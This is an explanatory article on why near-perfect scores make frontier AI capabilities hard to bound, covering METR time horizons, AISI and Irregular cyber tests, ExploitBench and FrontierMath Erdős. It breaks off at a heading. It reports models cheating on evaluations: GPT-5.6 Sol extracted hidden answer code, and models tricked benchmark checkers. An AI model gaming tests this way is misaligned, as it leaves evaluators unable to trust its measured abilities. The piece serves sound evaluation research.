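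The safeguards may offer less reassurance in future. Haigh expects similar abilities to appear during 2027 in open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the files needed to run and modify them, so users can often remove the safeguards. Haigh estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind leading models. A comparison by AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so a delay of four to seven months would end between January and April 2027. Haigh advises organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. His practical advice, such as removing unnecessary internet access and protecting administrators' accounts, is mostly old, but he says it is now more urgent.

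### Two generations of model

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is the best evidence that Zero Energy was a demanding test. If Sol ran on the same version of the network, it had the same advantage from the router error, so the error didn't make the range so easy that any strong recent model could solve it.

The more times Sol tried and failed, the stronger the evidence that its success rate is low. If it made 12 attempts, a model with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all of them about 28 per cent of the time. Sol's true rate could therefore be well above zero, but it is very unlikely to be close to the Astra models' rate.

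A jump from no successes to a full score can also make the change in ability look larger than it was. As the arithmetic for The Last Ones showed, a small improvement at each step of a long attack can raise the completion rate sharply. Nobody knows whether Zero Energy breaks down into similar steps, but if it does, a modest improvement at each one could have produced the jump.

Irregular's results fit this picture. GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, but Sol was not far behind it on single-skill tasks. The gap was much wider on Zero Energy, where a model had to combine many skills without making a mistake that ended the attack.

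On The Last Ones, AISI could measure a failed run's progress by counting the steps it had completed. Zero Energy had no planned route where AISI could set checkpoints in advance, and only the correct hash counted as success, so Sol would have scored zero whether it got stuck at the beginning or just before the goal. AISI could learn more by studying the failed runs, but it would have to judge how close each one came without knowing every way to finish.

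Zero Energy therefore separates Sol from the two Astra models but doesn't locate the bend in any model's capability curve. The range lies in the hard zone of Sol's curve and the easy zone of the Astra models' curves. Sol's bend is at some lower difficulty, perhaps between Irregular's single-skill tasks and Zero Energy, and the Astra models' bends are at some higher difficulty. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which suggests that its limit may not be far above Zero Energy, but the two organisations used different targets and have no common scale. The two Astra models also have the same score, so the success rate can't show which has the higher limit.

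## Why does a full score set no upper bound?

Designers of school and university exams also have to compare candidates who answer every question correctly. They often use item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. AI evaluators have borrowed its central formula, which draws the capability curve as an S-shaped line called a logistic curve:

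chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The model's ability and the task's difficulty are on the same scale. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The larger the slope, a, the more quickly success gives way to failure as tasks get harder.

If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the formula gives a success rate of 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units above the task's difficulty succeeds about 88 per cent of the time, and a model 2 units below it about 12 per cent. As a model's ability rises further above the task's difficulty, its success rate approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it.

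Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, because only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. It is convenient to measure this gap in units of 1/a.

### Twelve successes in twelve runs

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 12 successes is p¹². To find a lower bound on p, an evaluator sets this chance to 5 per cent, a common threshold. Solving p¹² = 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/12), or about 78 per cent. At any lower success rate, a full score would occur less than one time in 20.

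This success rate of 78 per cent means about 3.5 successes for every failure, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.26. By the logistic formula, the model's ability is therefore at least 1.26/a above the task's difficulty.

The same method gives no upper bound, because no ability is too high to produce a full score.

| Ability above difficulty | Success rate per run | Chance of 12 successes in 12 |
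|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 1.26/a | 78% | 5% |
| 2/a | 88% | 22% |
| 3/a | 95% | 56% |
| 5/a | 99.3% | 92% |
| 10/a | 99.995% | 99.9% |

The *likelihood* is the chance of the observed result, considered as a function of ability. Statisticians usually take the ability with the highest likelihood as the best estimate. With a full score, the likelihood keeps rising as ability rises, so it has no highest point and there is no finite best estimate.

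A single failure would set an upper bound. With 11 successes in 12 runs, the likelihood peaks at a success rate of 92 per cent, which puts the model's ability 2.4/a above the task's difficulty. The upper bound is 5.5/a above the difficulty, because a model with any greater ability would have less than a 5 per cent chance of failing at least once in 12 runs. But if AISI had counted the GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure problem cut short as a failure, the resulting bound would have had nothing to do with the model's ability.

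### A scale that stops at 100 kilograms

A full score is what statisticians call a *censored measurement*. Suppose three people who weigh 80, 90 and 130 kilograms step on a bathroom scale that stops at 100. It shows 80, 90 and 100. The last reading is correct if we understand it as "at least 100". If we treat it as an exact weight, the average comes out at 90 kilograms instead of 100. The heaviest person could gain 20 kilograms without changing the reading. Weighing that person 50 times would produce 50 identical readings, which could easily be mistaken for a precise measurement.

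People can make the same mistakes with full scores. Two models that both score 100 per cent look equally able, and progress from one to the next seems to have stopped. The analogy isn't perfect, because a scale gives the same reading for every weight above its maximum, while two models with full scores can still have different underlying success rates, such as 95 and 99.9 per cent. Enough runs could in principle distinguish them, but the number needed grows quickly as the success rates approach 100 per cent.

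### Why more runs help so little

An AI model will almost certainly succeed at a task that is very easy for it, whether its ability is high or extremely high, so the outcome barely helps to distinguish the two. In the logistic model, the information that one run provides about ability is proportional to p(1−p), the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.0475 at 95 per cent and 0.0099 at 99 per cent. One run at 50 per cent provides about as much information as five runs at 95 per cent or 25 at 99 per cent.

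Estimating a model's ability costs much more when the model almost always solves the task. For a standard error of 0.5/a, an evaluator needs about 16 runs on a task the model solves half the time, 84 on one it solves 95 per cent of the time, and 404 on one it solves 99 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 404 runs at that price would cost about $68,000.

If the model never fails, extra runs raise the lower bound but never provide an upper one. After 120 successes in 120 runs, the lower bound would be 3.7/a above the task's difficulty, and after 1,200 in 1,200 it would be 6/a above. Each tenfold increase in runs adds about 2.3/a. Twelve successes on a new task harder by 2.4/a would raise the lower bound as much as 108 more successes on the old one. The new task might also produce some failures, which would give the evaluator an upper bound too.

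These calculations treat the task's difficulty for the model as known. But a task can be unusually easy or hard for a particular model for reasons that have little to do with the model's general ability, and the model will then succeed or fail almost every time. Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern in data on 26 AI models and 228 software tasks. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. Their analysis gives less weight to repeated runs of the same task because much of the information in them is redundant. Twelve successes on one task are weaker evidence of general ability than one success on each of 12 different tasks.

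### How METR measures time horizons

Using many tasks helps an evaluator find an upper bound only if the model fails some of them. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the research nonprofit METR relies on a mix of tasks that a model can and can't solve, which lets it set both a lower and an upper bound on the model's ability.

METR expresses ability as a *time horizon*. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with this formula:

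chance of success = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here σ(x) is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. The formula is the one from item response theory, with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and β in place of a. But METR gets the difficulty from timing people, rather than from the test-takers' own results as is normal in item response theory.

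For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on every task, six times per task in the current version, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a 50 per cent success rate. The original 170 tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and the current suite has 228.

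The curve averages over tasks that vary a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time. A suite therefore needs many tasks of each length, or a few unusually easy or hard ones will distort the estimate.

### Where METR's suite runs out

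METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Within that interval, the estimate could be too low by a factor of 5.5 or too high by a factor of 2.4. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy", and attributes the difficulty of measuring the model's time horizon to its success on some of the hardest tasks.

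METR's method for calculating intervals shows why a few failures matter so much. METR refits the curve to thousands of random resamples of its results, in which some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Suppose all of a model's failures came from three of the 228 tasks. In a simple version of this procedure, about 5 per cent of resamples would omit all three tasks. Those resamples would contain only successes, so they would give no finite time horizon. A 95 per cent interval excludes only the highest 2.5 per cent of estimates at its upper end, so that end would be infinite.

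In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. At the same time, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current suite has too few tasks that long. According to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less.

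A fitted time horizon can be longer than every task in the suite. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 50 per cent time horizon is typically four to six times as long as its 80 per cent one. If the ratio is five, a model that solves 80 per cent of 30-hour tasks has a 50 per cent time horizon of 150 hours, even if the suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

This extrapolation assumes that difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate, but that isn't always true even within the suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They see no reason to assume that new, longer tasks would follow the existing trend.

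Some fitting methods also produce a finite estimate where the data alone would give none. Regularization penalizes extreme values, which pulls the estimate down. If a model has solved every task, the size of the penalty determines the estimate. METR reports that in March 2026 it corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its measurements.

The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14 per cent. If the human times were systematically too short or too long, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. An estimate of 16 hours could then be 7 or 37. A person who gives up after ten hours provides a censored measurement too, because finishing would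 have taken longer. Including these failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

### Would a stricter standard solve the problem?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks only because METR requires 50 per cent success. He argues that the suite still has plenty of room to measure improvement if evaluators require 80 per cent, and more if they require 95.

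He is right that a stricter standard moves the measurement back towards tasks that METR has. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent time horizon of roughly three to four hours. But very strict standards need a different suite of tasks. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure 95 per cent time horizons with their data. If the same model's 80 per cent time horizon were a fifth of its 50 per cent one, its 99 per cent time horizon would be under five minutes. METR says that measuring 99 per cent time horizons accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

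A stricter standard suits a company that wants to know whether it can rely on a model, but an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability may need a looser one, such as a 10 per cent success rate. On the same assumptions, this model's 10 per cent time horizon would be about 200 hours, far longer than any task in the suite.

The more direct solution is to add harder tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Thirty new tasks of 32 hours each, with four attempts per task, would take 3,840 hours even if everyone succeeded.

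In November 2026, METR published its latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added to its suite tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models did poorly on some of the open-ended tasks. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are evidence of a limit on tasks that require judgement, but they can't set an upper bound for long software tasks, which call for a different mix of skills.

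### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI calculates time horizons for cyber security using the stricter 80 per cent standard, and it also ran out of hard enough tasks. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and resemble those in its suite. Mythos Preview got a full score on the suite's six longest tasks, which take eight to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 fell short on only one of them, and it solved that one every time too once AISI removed the token cap.

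Repeating the runs can't make up for having only six long tasks. If those six were a random sample of all cyber tasks of that length, the calculation used for 12 successful runs out of 12 could be applied to tasks, and solving all six would give a lower bound of 0.05^(1/6), or about 61 per cent, on the share of such tasks the model can solve. That is below AISI's 80 per cent standard, so the fitted curve must depend on the models' results on shorter tasks. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could include long tasks that are harder or easier for models, which would change its estimates. AISI also has few human completion times for the six longest tasks.

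AISI can calculate these time horizons only because of the token cap. Without it, the success rate never falls to 80 per cent within the suite, and there are too few failures to estimate where it would. The time horizon therefore depends heavily on the token budget. In separate tests by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 per cent cyber time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million to ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

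The problem also affects forecasts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Two models are little evidence for a new trend, and uncertainty about how far they exceeded the old ones makes it even harder to fit.

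### How the scoring of cheating can decide the result

When a model is close to a full score, the estimate depends on a handful of failures, so evaluators must be sure those runs really were failures. Cheating makes this difficult. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR (2026) had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

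METR calculated Sol's 50 per cent time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The choice of rule also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview under METR's usual rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both.

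The rule for scoring cheating matters most when a model's score is near the top. Suppose a model attempts a task six times and cheats once. If it also has two honest successes and three honest failures, its success rate is 33 per cent with the cheating counted as a failure, 40 per cent with it discarded, and 50 per cent with it counted as a success. The choice of rule changes the estimate of the model's ability by at most 0.7/a. If the other five runs are all honest successes, counting the cheating as a failure gives a success rate of 83 per cent and puts the model's ability 1.6/a above the task's difficulty. Discarding the cheating or counting it as a success gives the model a full score, and there is then no finite estimate of its ability.

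None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as success can exaggerate a model's ability, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But it may have been able to do the task and cheated because that was easier, in which case counting the run as a failure understates its ability. If models cheat more often on hard tasks, discarding the runs in which they cheat removes the results that would locate the bend. In Sol's case, discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

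As long as METR detects the cheating, its usual rule gives a cautious lower bound, because the model gets credit only for honest work. But the same rule can make an upper bound too low. The upper limit of 40 hours depends partly on treating cheating as inability, and Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat. An evaluator therefore can't rely on that limit to rule out a dangerous ability.

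METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research and development. METR based these conclusions about the limits of Sol's abilities on evidence from outside the time-horizon test, namely the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

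## How hard is a task whose solution nobody knows?

METR can measure a model's ability in human working time because people have completed most of METR's tasks. Nobody had completed the Zero Energy range before the models did, so AISI had no human completion time for it. GPT-6.2 Astra's full score puts its ability above the difficulty of Zero Energy, but evaluators learn little about the model from that unless they can find out how hard the range was.

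Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. In the logistic model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so repeated runs can't separate the two. A model with ability 8 has the same chance of solving a task of difficulty 6 as a model with ability 4 has of solving a task of difficulty 2.

Testing more models on more tasks solves part of the problem. If one model succeeds at a task 50 per cent of the time and another succeeds 88 per cent of the time, the better model is 2/a more able, however hard the task is. With enough mixed results, evaluators can place every model and task on one relative scale. But they need outside information to say what a position on that scale means, such as whether a model at that level could break into a bank. And if every model fails a task, evaluators can work out only a minimum for its position on the scale.

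A planted solution provides some of this outside information, because the designers can estimate how much work it requires. Without one, an evaluator also has to consider whether a failed task was possible. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a hardened network has no route to the goal, and that the model would find a route, if one exists, in 80 per cent of runs. After one failure, the chance that no route exists rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68 per cent, so the failure is evidence about the network as well as the model.

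A surprising success should also make the evaluator reconsider how hard the task was. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the designers overlooked an easy route, and that the model is certain to succeed if there is one but has only a 5 per cent chance otherwise. If it succeeds, the chance that there was an easy route rises to 83 per cent. The evaluator can then read the logs to see which route the model took, whereas the logs of a failed run contain no successful route to examine.

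### Predicting difficulty before the test

With its FrontierCyber suite, Irregular tries to measure ability without planted solutions. The targets include phones, databases, networks and hosted software services. For each challenge, Irregular specifies the system, the goal and the model's starting position, including its access, tools and budget, but doesn't tell the model where to look or how to attack. The systems keep their normal defences where the test setup allows, although in one browser challenge Irregular turned off a protection that a real attacker would also have had to defeat.

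Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular rates its expected difficulty as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The rating depends on the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how closely other people have examined the system, how often they have found flaws, the likely number of steps in an attack, and the strength of the defences. For a phone or another device, Irregular starts with the score for similar software and adjusts it for the device and the goal.

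The difficulty of an open challenge depends on its easiest solution. A carefully reviewed program with strong defences may still contain one simple mistake that makes the challenge easy for any model that notices it. A system's general qualities are sensible things to consider, but predictions based on them will miss such exceptions.

After the run, Irregular compares its predictions with what the models did. Experts examine the methods behind full and partial solutions, with help from an AI grader calibrated against expert judgements. To detect partial progress, Irregular places markers in the systems. For example, a web browser on a phone should not be able to learn which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the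 goal.

Once a model has solved a challenge, experts can judge how hard its solution was, much as they could with a planted solution. Their judgement is only an estimate, because an easier solution may exist. For an unsolved challenge, they have the original prediction and perhaps some partial progress. Irregular therefore knows least about the difficulty of the challenges that the best models can't solve, which are the ones it would need to set an upper bound on the models' abilities.

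Irregular contrasts tasks with no known solution with planted flaws. It says designers know how hard a planted flaw is "by construction", so testing with planted flaws gives both an upper and a lower bound on a model's ability. That overstates what planting achieves, because a model may find an easier route than the planted one.

### FrontierCyber's results

Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the suite, which had 226 challenges.

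| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

These scores count only full solutions. Irregular does not state how many challenges each band contains or how many attempts each model had. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals give some indication of the band sizes. Sol solved 34 challenges but at most 17 per cent of any band, so there must be at least about 200 challenges outside the Elite band. That leaves at most about 26 for Elite, or about 30 after allowing for rounding. Many combinations of sizes fit the published figures, such as 35 Easy challenges, 66 Medium, 113 Hard and 12 Elite.

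Success should fall as difficulty rises, but Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard bands, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance could explain Astra's result, because its Hard score is 9 percentage points above its Medium score and, with the band sizes above, that difference has a standard error of about 7 points.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for Sol's scores. In the logistic model, Astra's results imply that, compared with Easy challenges, Medium ones are about 1.4/a harder and Hard ones about 1/a harder. Given Sol's 14 per cent on the Easy band, it should have solved about 4 per cent of Medium challenges and 6 per cent of Hard ones. With the same band sizes, that is about 9 solutions across the two bands, but Sol's actual scores correspond to 29.

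Wrong predictions could produce this pattern. If each of the three bands contained a similar share of challenges that were actually very easy, Sol would have solved those and little else. Astra improved on Sol's results much more in the Easy band than in the other two, which suggests that many of the challenges Sol failed there were only slightly too hard for it, while more of those it failed in the Medium and Hard bands were much too hard.

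The mix of challenges may also have contributed. Some use older software with publicly known flaws, so a model has to work out an attack but doesn't have to discover the flaw. Irregular labels these challenges separately, but its published scores combine them with the rest. If the Hard band contained more of them than the Medium band, a model could do better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones even if the difficulty predictions for newly discovered flaws were right.

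If 12 Elite challenges had been no harder for Astra than the Hard ones, it would have had only a 0.3 per cent chance of failing them all, so its score of zero is evidence that they are harder. Sol would have had an 11 per cent chance, so its zero is much weaker evidence. Neither score shows whether a slightly better model could solve the Elite challenges, or whether they have solutions at all.

Irregular says evaluators should judge ability from the whole suite because the prediction for any one challenge can be wrong. Errors tend to average out over many challenges, unless the predictions are wrong in the same direction. For example, if Irregular consistently overestimates how much past scrutiny protects a system, adding more well-reviewed systems will repeat the mistake.

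Difficulty also changes over time. A newly published flaw can make a challenge easier, and a security update can make it harder. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. Under this rule, a June score can't be compared with a September score even on identical challenges, because information published over the summer may have made them easier.

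### What can expert review establish?

Before testing a model on a target, designers can ask security experts to look for ways in, then close any the experts find. If the experts find none, that shows only that they could not find one with the time and tools they had. The NCSC's reviewers reportedly found no complete route through Zero Energy, but the Astra models found one in every completed run.

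The value of a clean review depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a route if one existed. Suppose a network has a 50 per cent chance of containing a route to the goal. If the reviewers would find an existing route 90 per cent of the time, a clean review reduces that chance to 9 per cent. If they would find it only half the time, a clean review reduces the chance only to 33 per cent.

Designers could estimate what share of mistakes the reviewers catch by planting some deliberately, a method called error seeding, as long as they removed the planted mistakes before testing the model. But the estimate might not account for combinations of small weaknesses that each look harmless on their own.

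Expert review can miss a lot, even in widely used software. In the FrontierCyber tests, Astra found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source database system. The flaw affected several release lines, including the latest version at the time. OpenAI reports that in its own expert-led tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Products like these usually receive years of scrutiny from their developers and outside researchers, far more than a newly built test network can.

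A review that finds no way in is still some evidence that the target is hard for human experts. Reviewers are more likely to find obvious routes, so any that remain are probably hard to find for people with similar skills, though they may not be equally hard for a model. The review cannot show that there is no way in.

### Searching for routes automatically

AI models can do some of this searching themselves. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied the programs that check whether a model has completed a test task. A model that tricks the checker gets full marks without doing the work, which is another kind of unplanned route to success.

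The researchers asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 computing tasks, without showing them the checkers' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. The exact share is uncertain, because a follow-up paper by an overlapping team reports the same number of cheating runs, 3,632, but counts 409 vulnerable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 per cent.

To repair the checkers, Zhong and colleagues gave AI models three roles. An attacker looks for a way to cheat, a fixer changes the checker to block it, and a solver confirms that an honest solution still passes. The process repeats until the attacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

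The checker may still have weaknesses when the attacker gives up. The researchers tested their method on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips. In the simplest version, the attacker could not read the checker's code and the fixers did not share repairs between tasks. The checker counted as robust after two rounds. A stronger model then cheated successfully in 52 per cent of attempts when the researchers gave it publicly reported tricks, compared with 62 per cent before the repairs. When the attacker could read the code and the fixers shared their repairs, the final success rate for cheating was zero.

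Another KernelBench task shows that a long run of failures can prove little. Twice, attackers that could read the checker's code used a trick that made their programs look thousands of times faster than they were. Models without access to the code never found the trick in 49 attempts. The trick did not strictly require seeing the code, but an evaluator who relied on those 49 attempts would not have known it existed.

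Hardening can also make a task impossible. For KernelBench, the researchers checked that honest work still passed by using a fixed reference solution in place of the AI solver. That solution did not use a standard method that the task instructions recommended, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked the method. The final checker rejected every attack in the researchers' tests, but also every honest solution. Any model would have scored zero, however capable. After the researchers removed the excessive restrictions, the checker accepted 98 per cent of one model's honest attempts and 92 per cent of another's, and still blocked all the attacks.

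On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, the researchers did use an AI solver. After the repairs, a stronger model cheated successfully without help in 17 per cent of attempts, down from 39 per cent. But the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 per cent. In one task, a new test blocked a way of cheating but also rejected reasonable solutions that took a different mathematical approach.

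Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the method by moving each checker into a separate environment and testing every repair against saved honest solutions and a new attempt by a solver. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5's honest success rate fell only from 93 to 91 per cent, compared with a fall to 71 per cent without these and other checks on the repairs. The new attempts mattered because saved solutions cover only approaches already tried. One repaired checker accepted all 11 saved solutions for a task but would have rejected a new, legitimate one.

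The repaired checkers appear more secure when the attacker cannot see them. Hardening reduced Claude Opus 5's rate of successful cheating from 70 to 12 per cent of attempts when it could not see the checker, and from 99 to 63 per cent when it could. The latter rate was still falling when hardening stopped, from 77 per cent after two rounds to 67 after ten and 63 after 15, so more searching would probably have found more weaknesses.

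Evaluators who harden a network can close routes in a similar way, but they may have no equivalent of the honest solver. These benchmark tasks come with reference solutions, so the researchers can check that the tasks can still be solved. If a network has no known route to the goal, its designers can't tell whether their latest repair made an attack harder or made it impossible.

### One model, two versions of ExploitBench

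A test built on published flaws may measure memory as well as skill. OpenAI had this problem with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives a description of each flaw, the fix, and the affected code, but no working attack. It earns credit for reaching up to 16 stages, and full credit for taking control of the program. OpenAI combines the progress from five attempts at each flaw.

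Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspects that knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 39 per cent on this version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent on the original and 5.5 per cent on the new one.

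The drop from 100 to 39 per cent doesn't directly measure how much Astra had memorised, because the tests differ in other ways. The new one uses official Chrome releases as well as V8 on its own, and OpenAI describes it as a test of whether the model can take full control. The scoring may also differ. 39 per cent of 20 flaws is 7.8, so the score can't be a simple count of the flaws Astra exploited. If it is an average over repeated attempts, it isn't comparable with the original score, which combines the progress from five attempts. If Astra had a 39 per cent chance of exploiting each flaw on each attempt, it would exploit about 92 per cent of them within five attempts. Extra attempts would make no difference if it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others.

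The highest possible score is also unknown. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow full control under the test's restrictions, so 100 per cent may be out of reach. If only 12 flaws allowed it, an average score of 39 per cent would be 65 per cent of the maximum. The designers know where the flaws are but not whether each one allows full control, so they can't tell how many failures were due to the model and how many to an impossible task.

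OpenAI says Sol's score was artificially low because the test limited each attempt to 300 turns, and that Sol scored 11.5 per cent at similar settings when it reached its limits less often. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's in the original comparison, and about three times Sol's if the 11.5 per cent figure is used.

The new version still avoids the main fault of the old one, because Astra's score leaves room for both improvement and decline. Astra also unexpectedly discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in its attacks.

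### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems also have unknown difficulty, but a computer can check every step of a proposed solution written in the programming language Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test of 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

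The open problems reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answer, and they let evaluators count failures. AI companies had announced solutions to several open problems, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that they disclosed little about the experiments behind their results. Readers of these announcements can't tell how many other problems the model tried or how much the attempts cost. In Epoch's test, every model gets one attempt at each of the same 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

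GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. It scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. The scores suggest that Astra's limit in mathematics lies between the two sets, but the first set also requires proofs in Lean, and Epoch warns that writing them adds to the work. A model might find a correct argument in ordinary mathematical language and run out of budget before it could translate the argument into Lean.

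Another risk is that the Lean version of a conjecture contains a mistake that makes it much easier than the original, just as the router error made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended. Checking the proof would not reveal the mistake, because the proof would be correct for the problem as written.

Later solutions can show that some of the problems a model failed on were solvable. Epoch AI (2026) has since listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, by people as well as AI. If those 17 include the two that Astra solved, the model failed on at least 15 solvable problems. It didn't fail on those because they were impossible, although more money or further attempts might have changed the result.

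The 17 solutions also show why how long a problem has been open is a poor measure of its difficulty. Some problems stay open because many mathematicians have tried and failed, and others because few have tried, so it matters who searched and how hard, as it does with a clean security review. Bloom's selection should have removed many of the easiest problems, but a quarter of the set was solved within months anyway.

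Mathematics has one advantage over network security as a source of unsolved tasks, which is that a conjecture usually has either a proof or a disproof, while a hardened network may have no route to the goal. But the standard axioms of mathematics leave some statements undecided, and a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find. For the 51 problems still on Epoch's list, an evaluator can't yet tell whether Astra missed a short argument or faced a problem that will remain open for decades.

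## When does a failure set an upper bound?

A model's failure on a task shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions. To conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators need an argument that links the failure to the danger. Researchers call this an *inability argument*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

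### The rule-out argument

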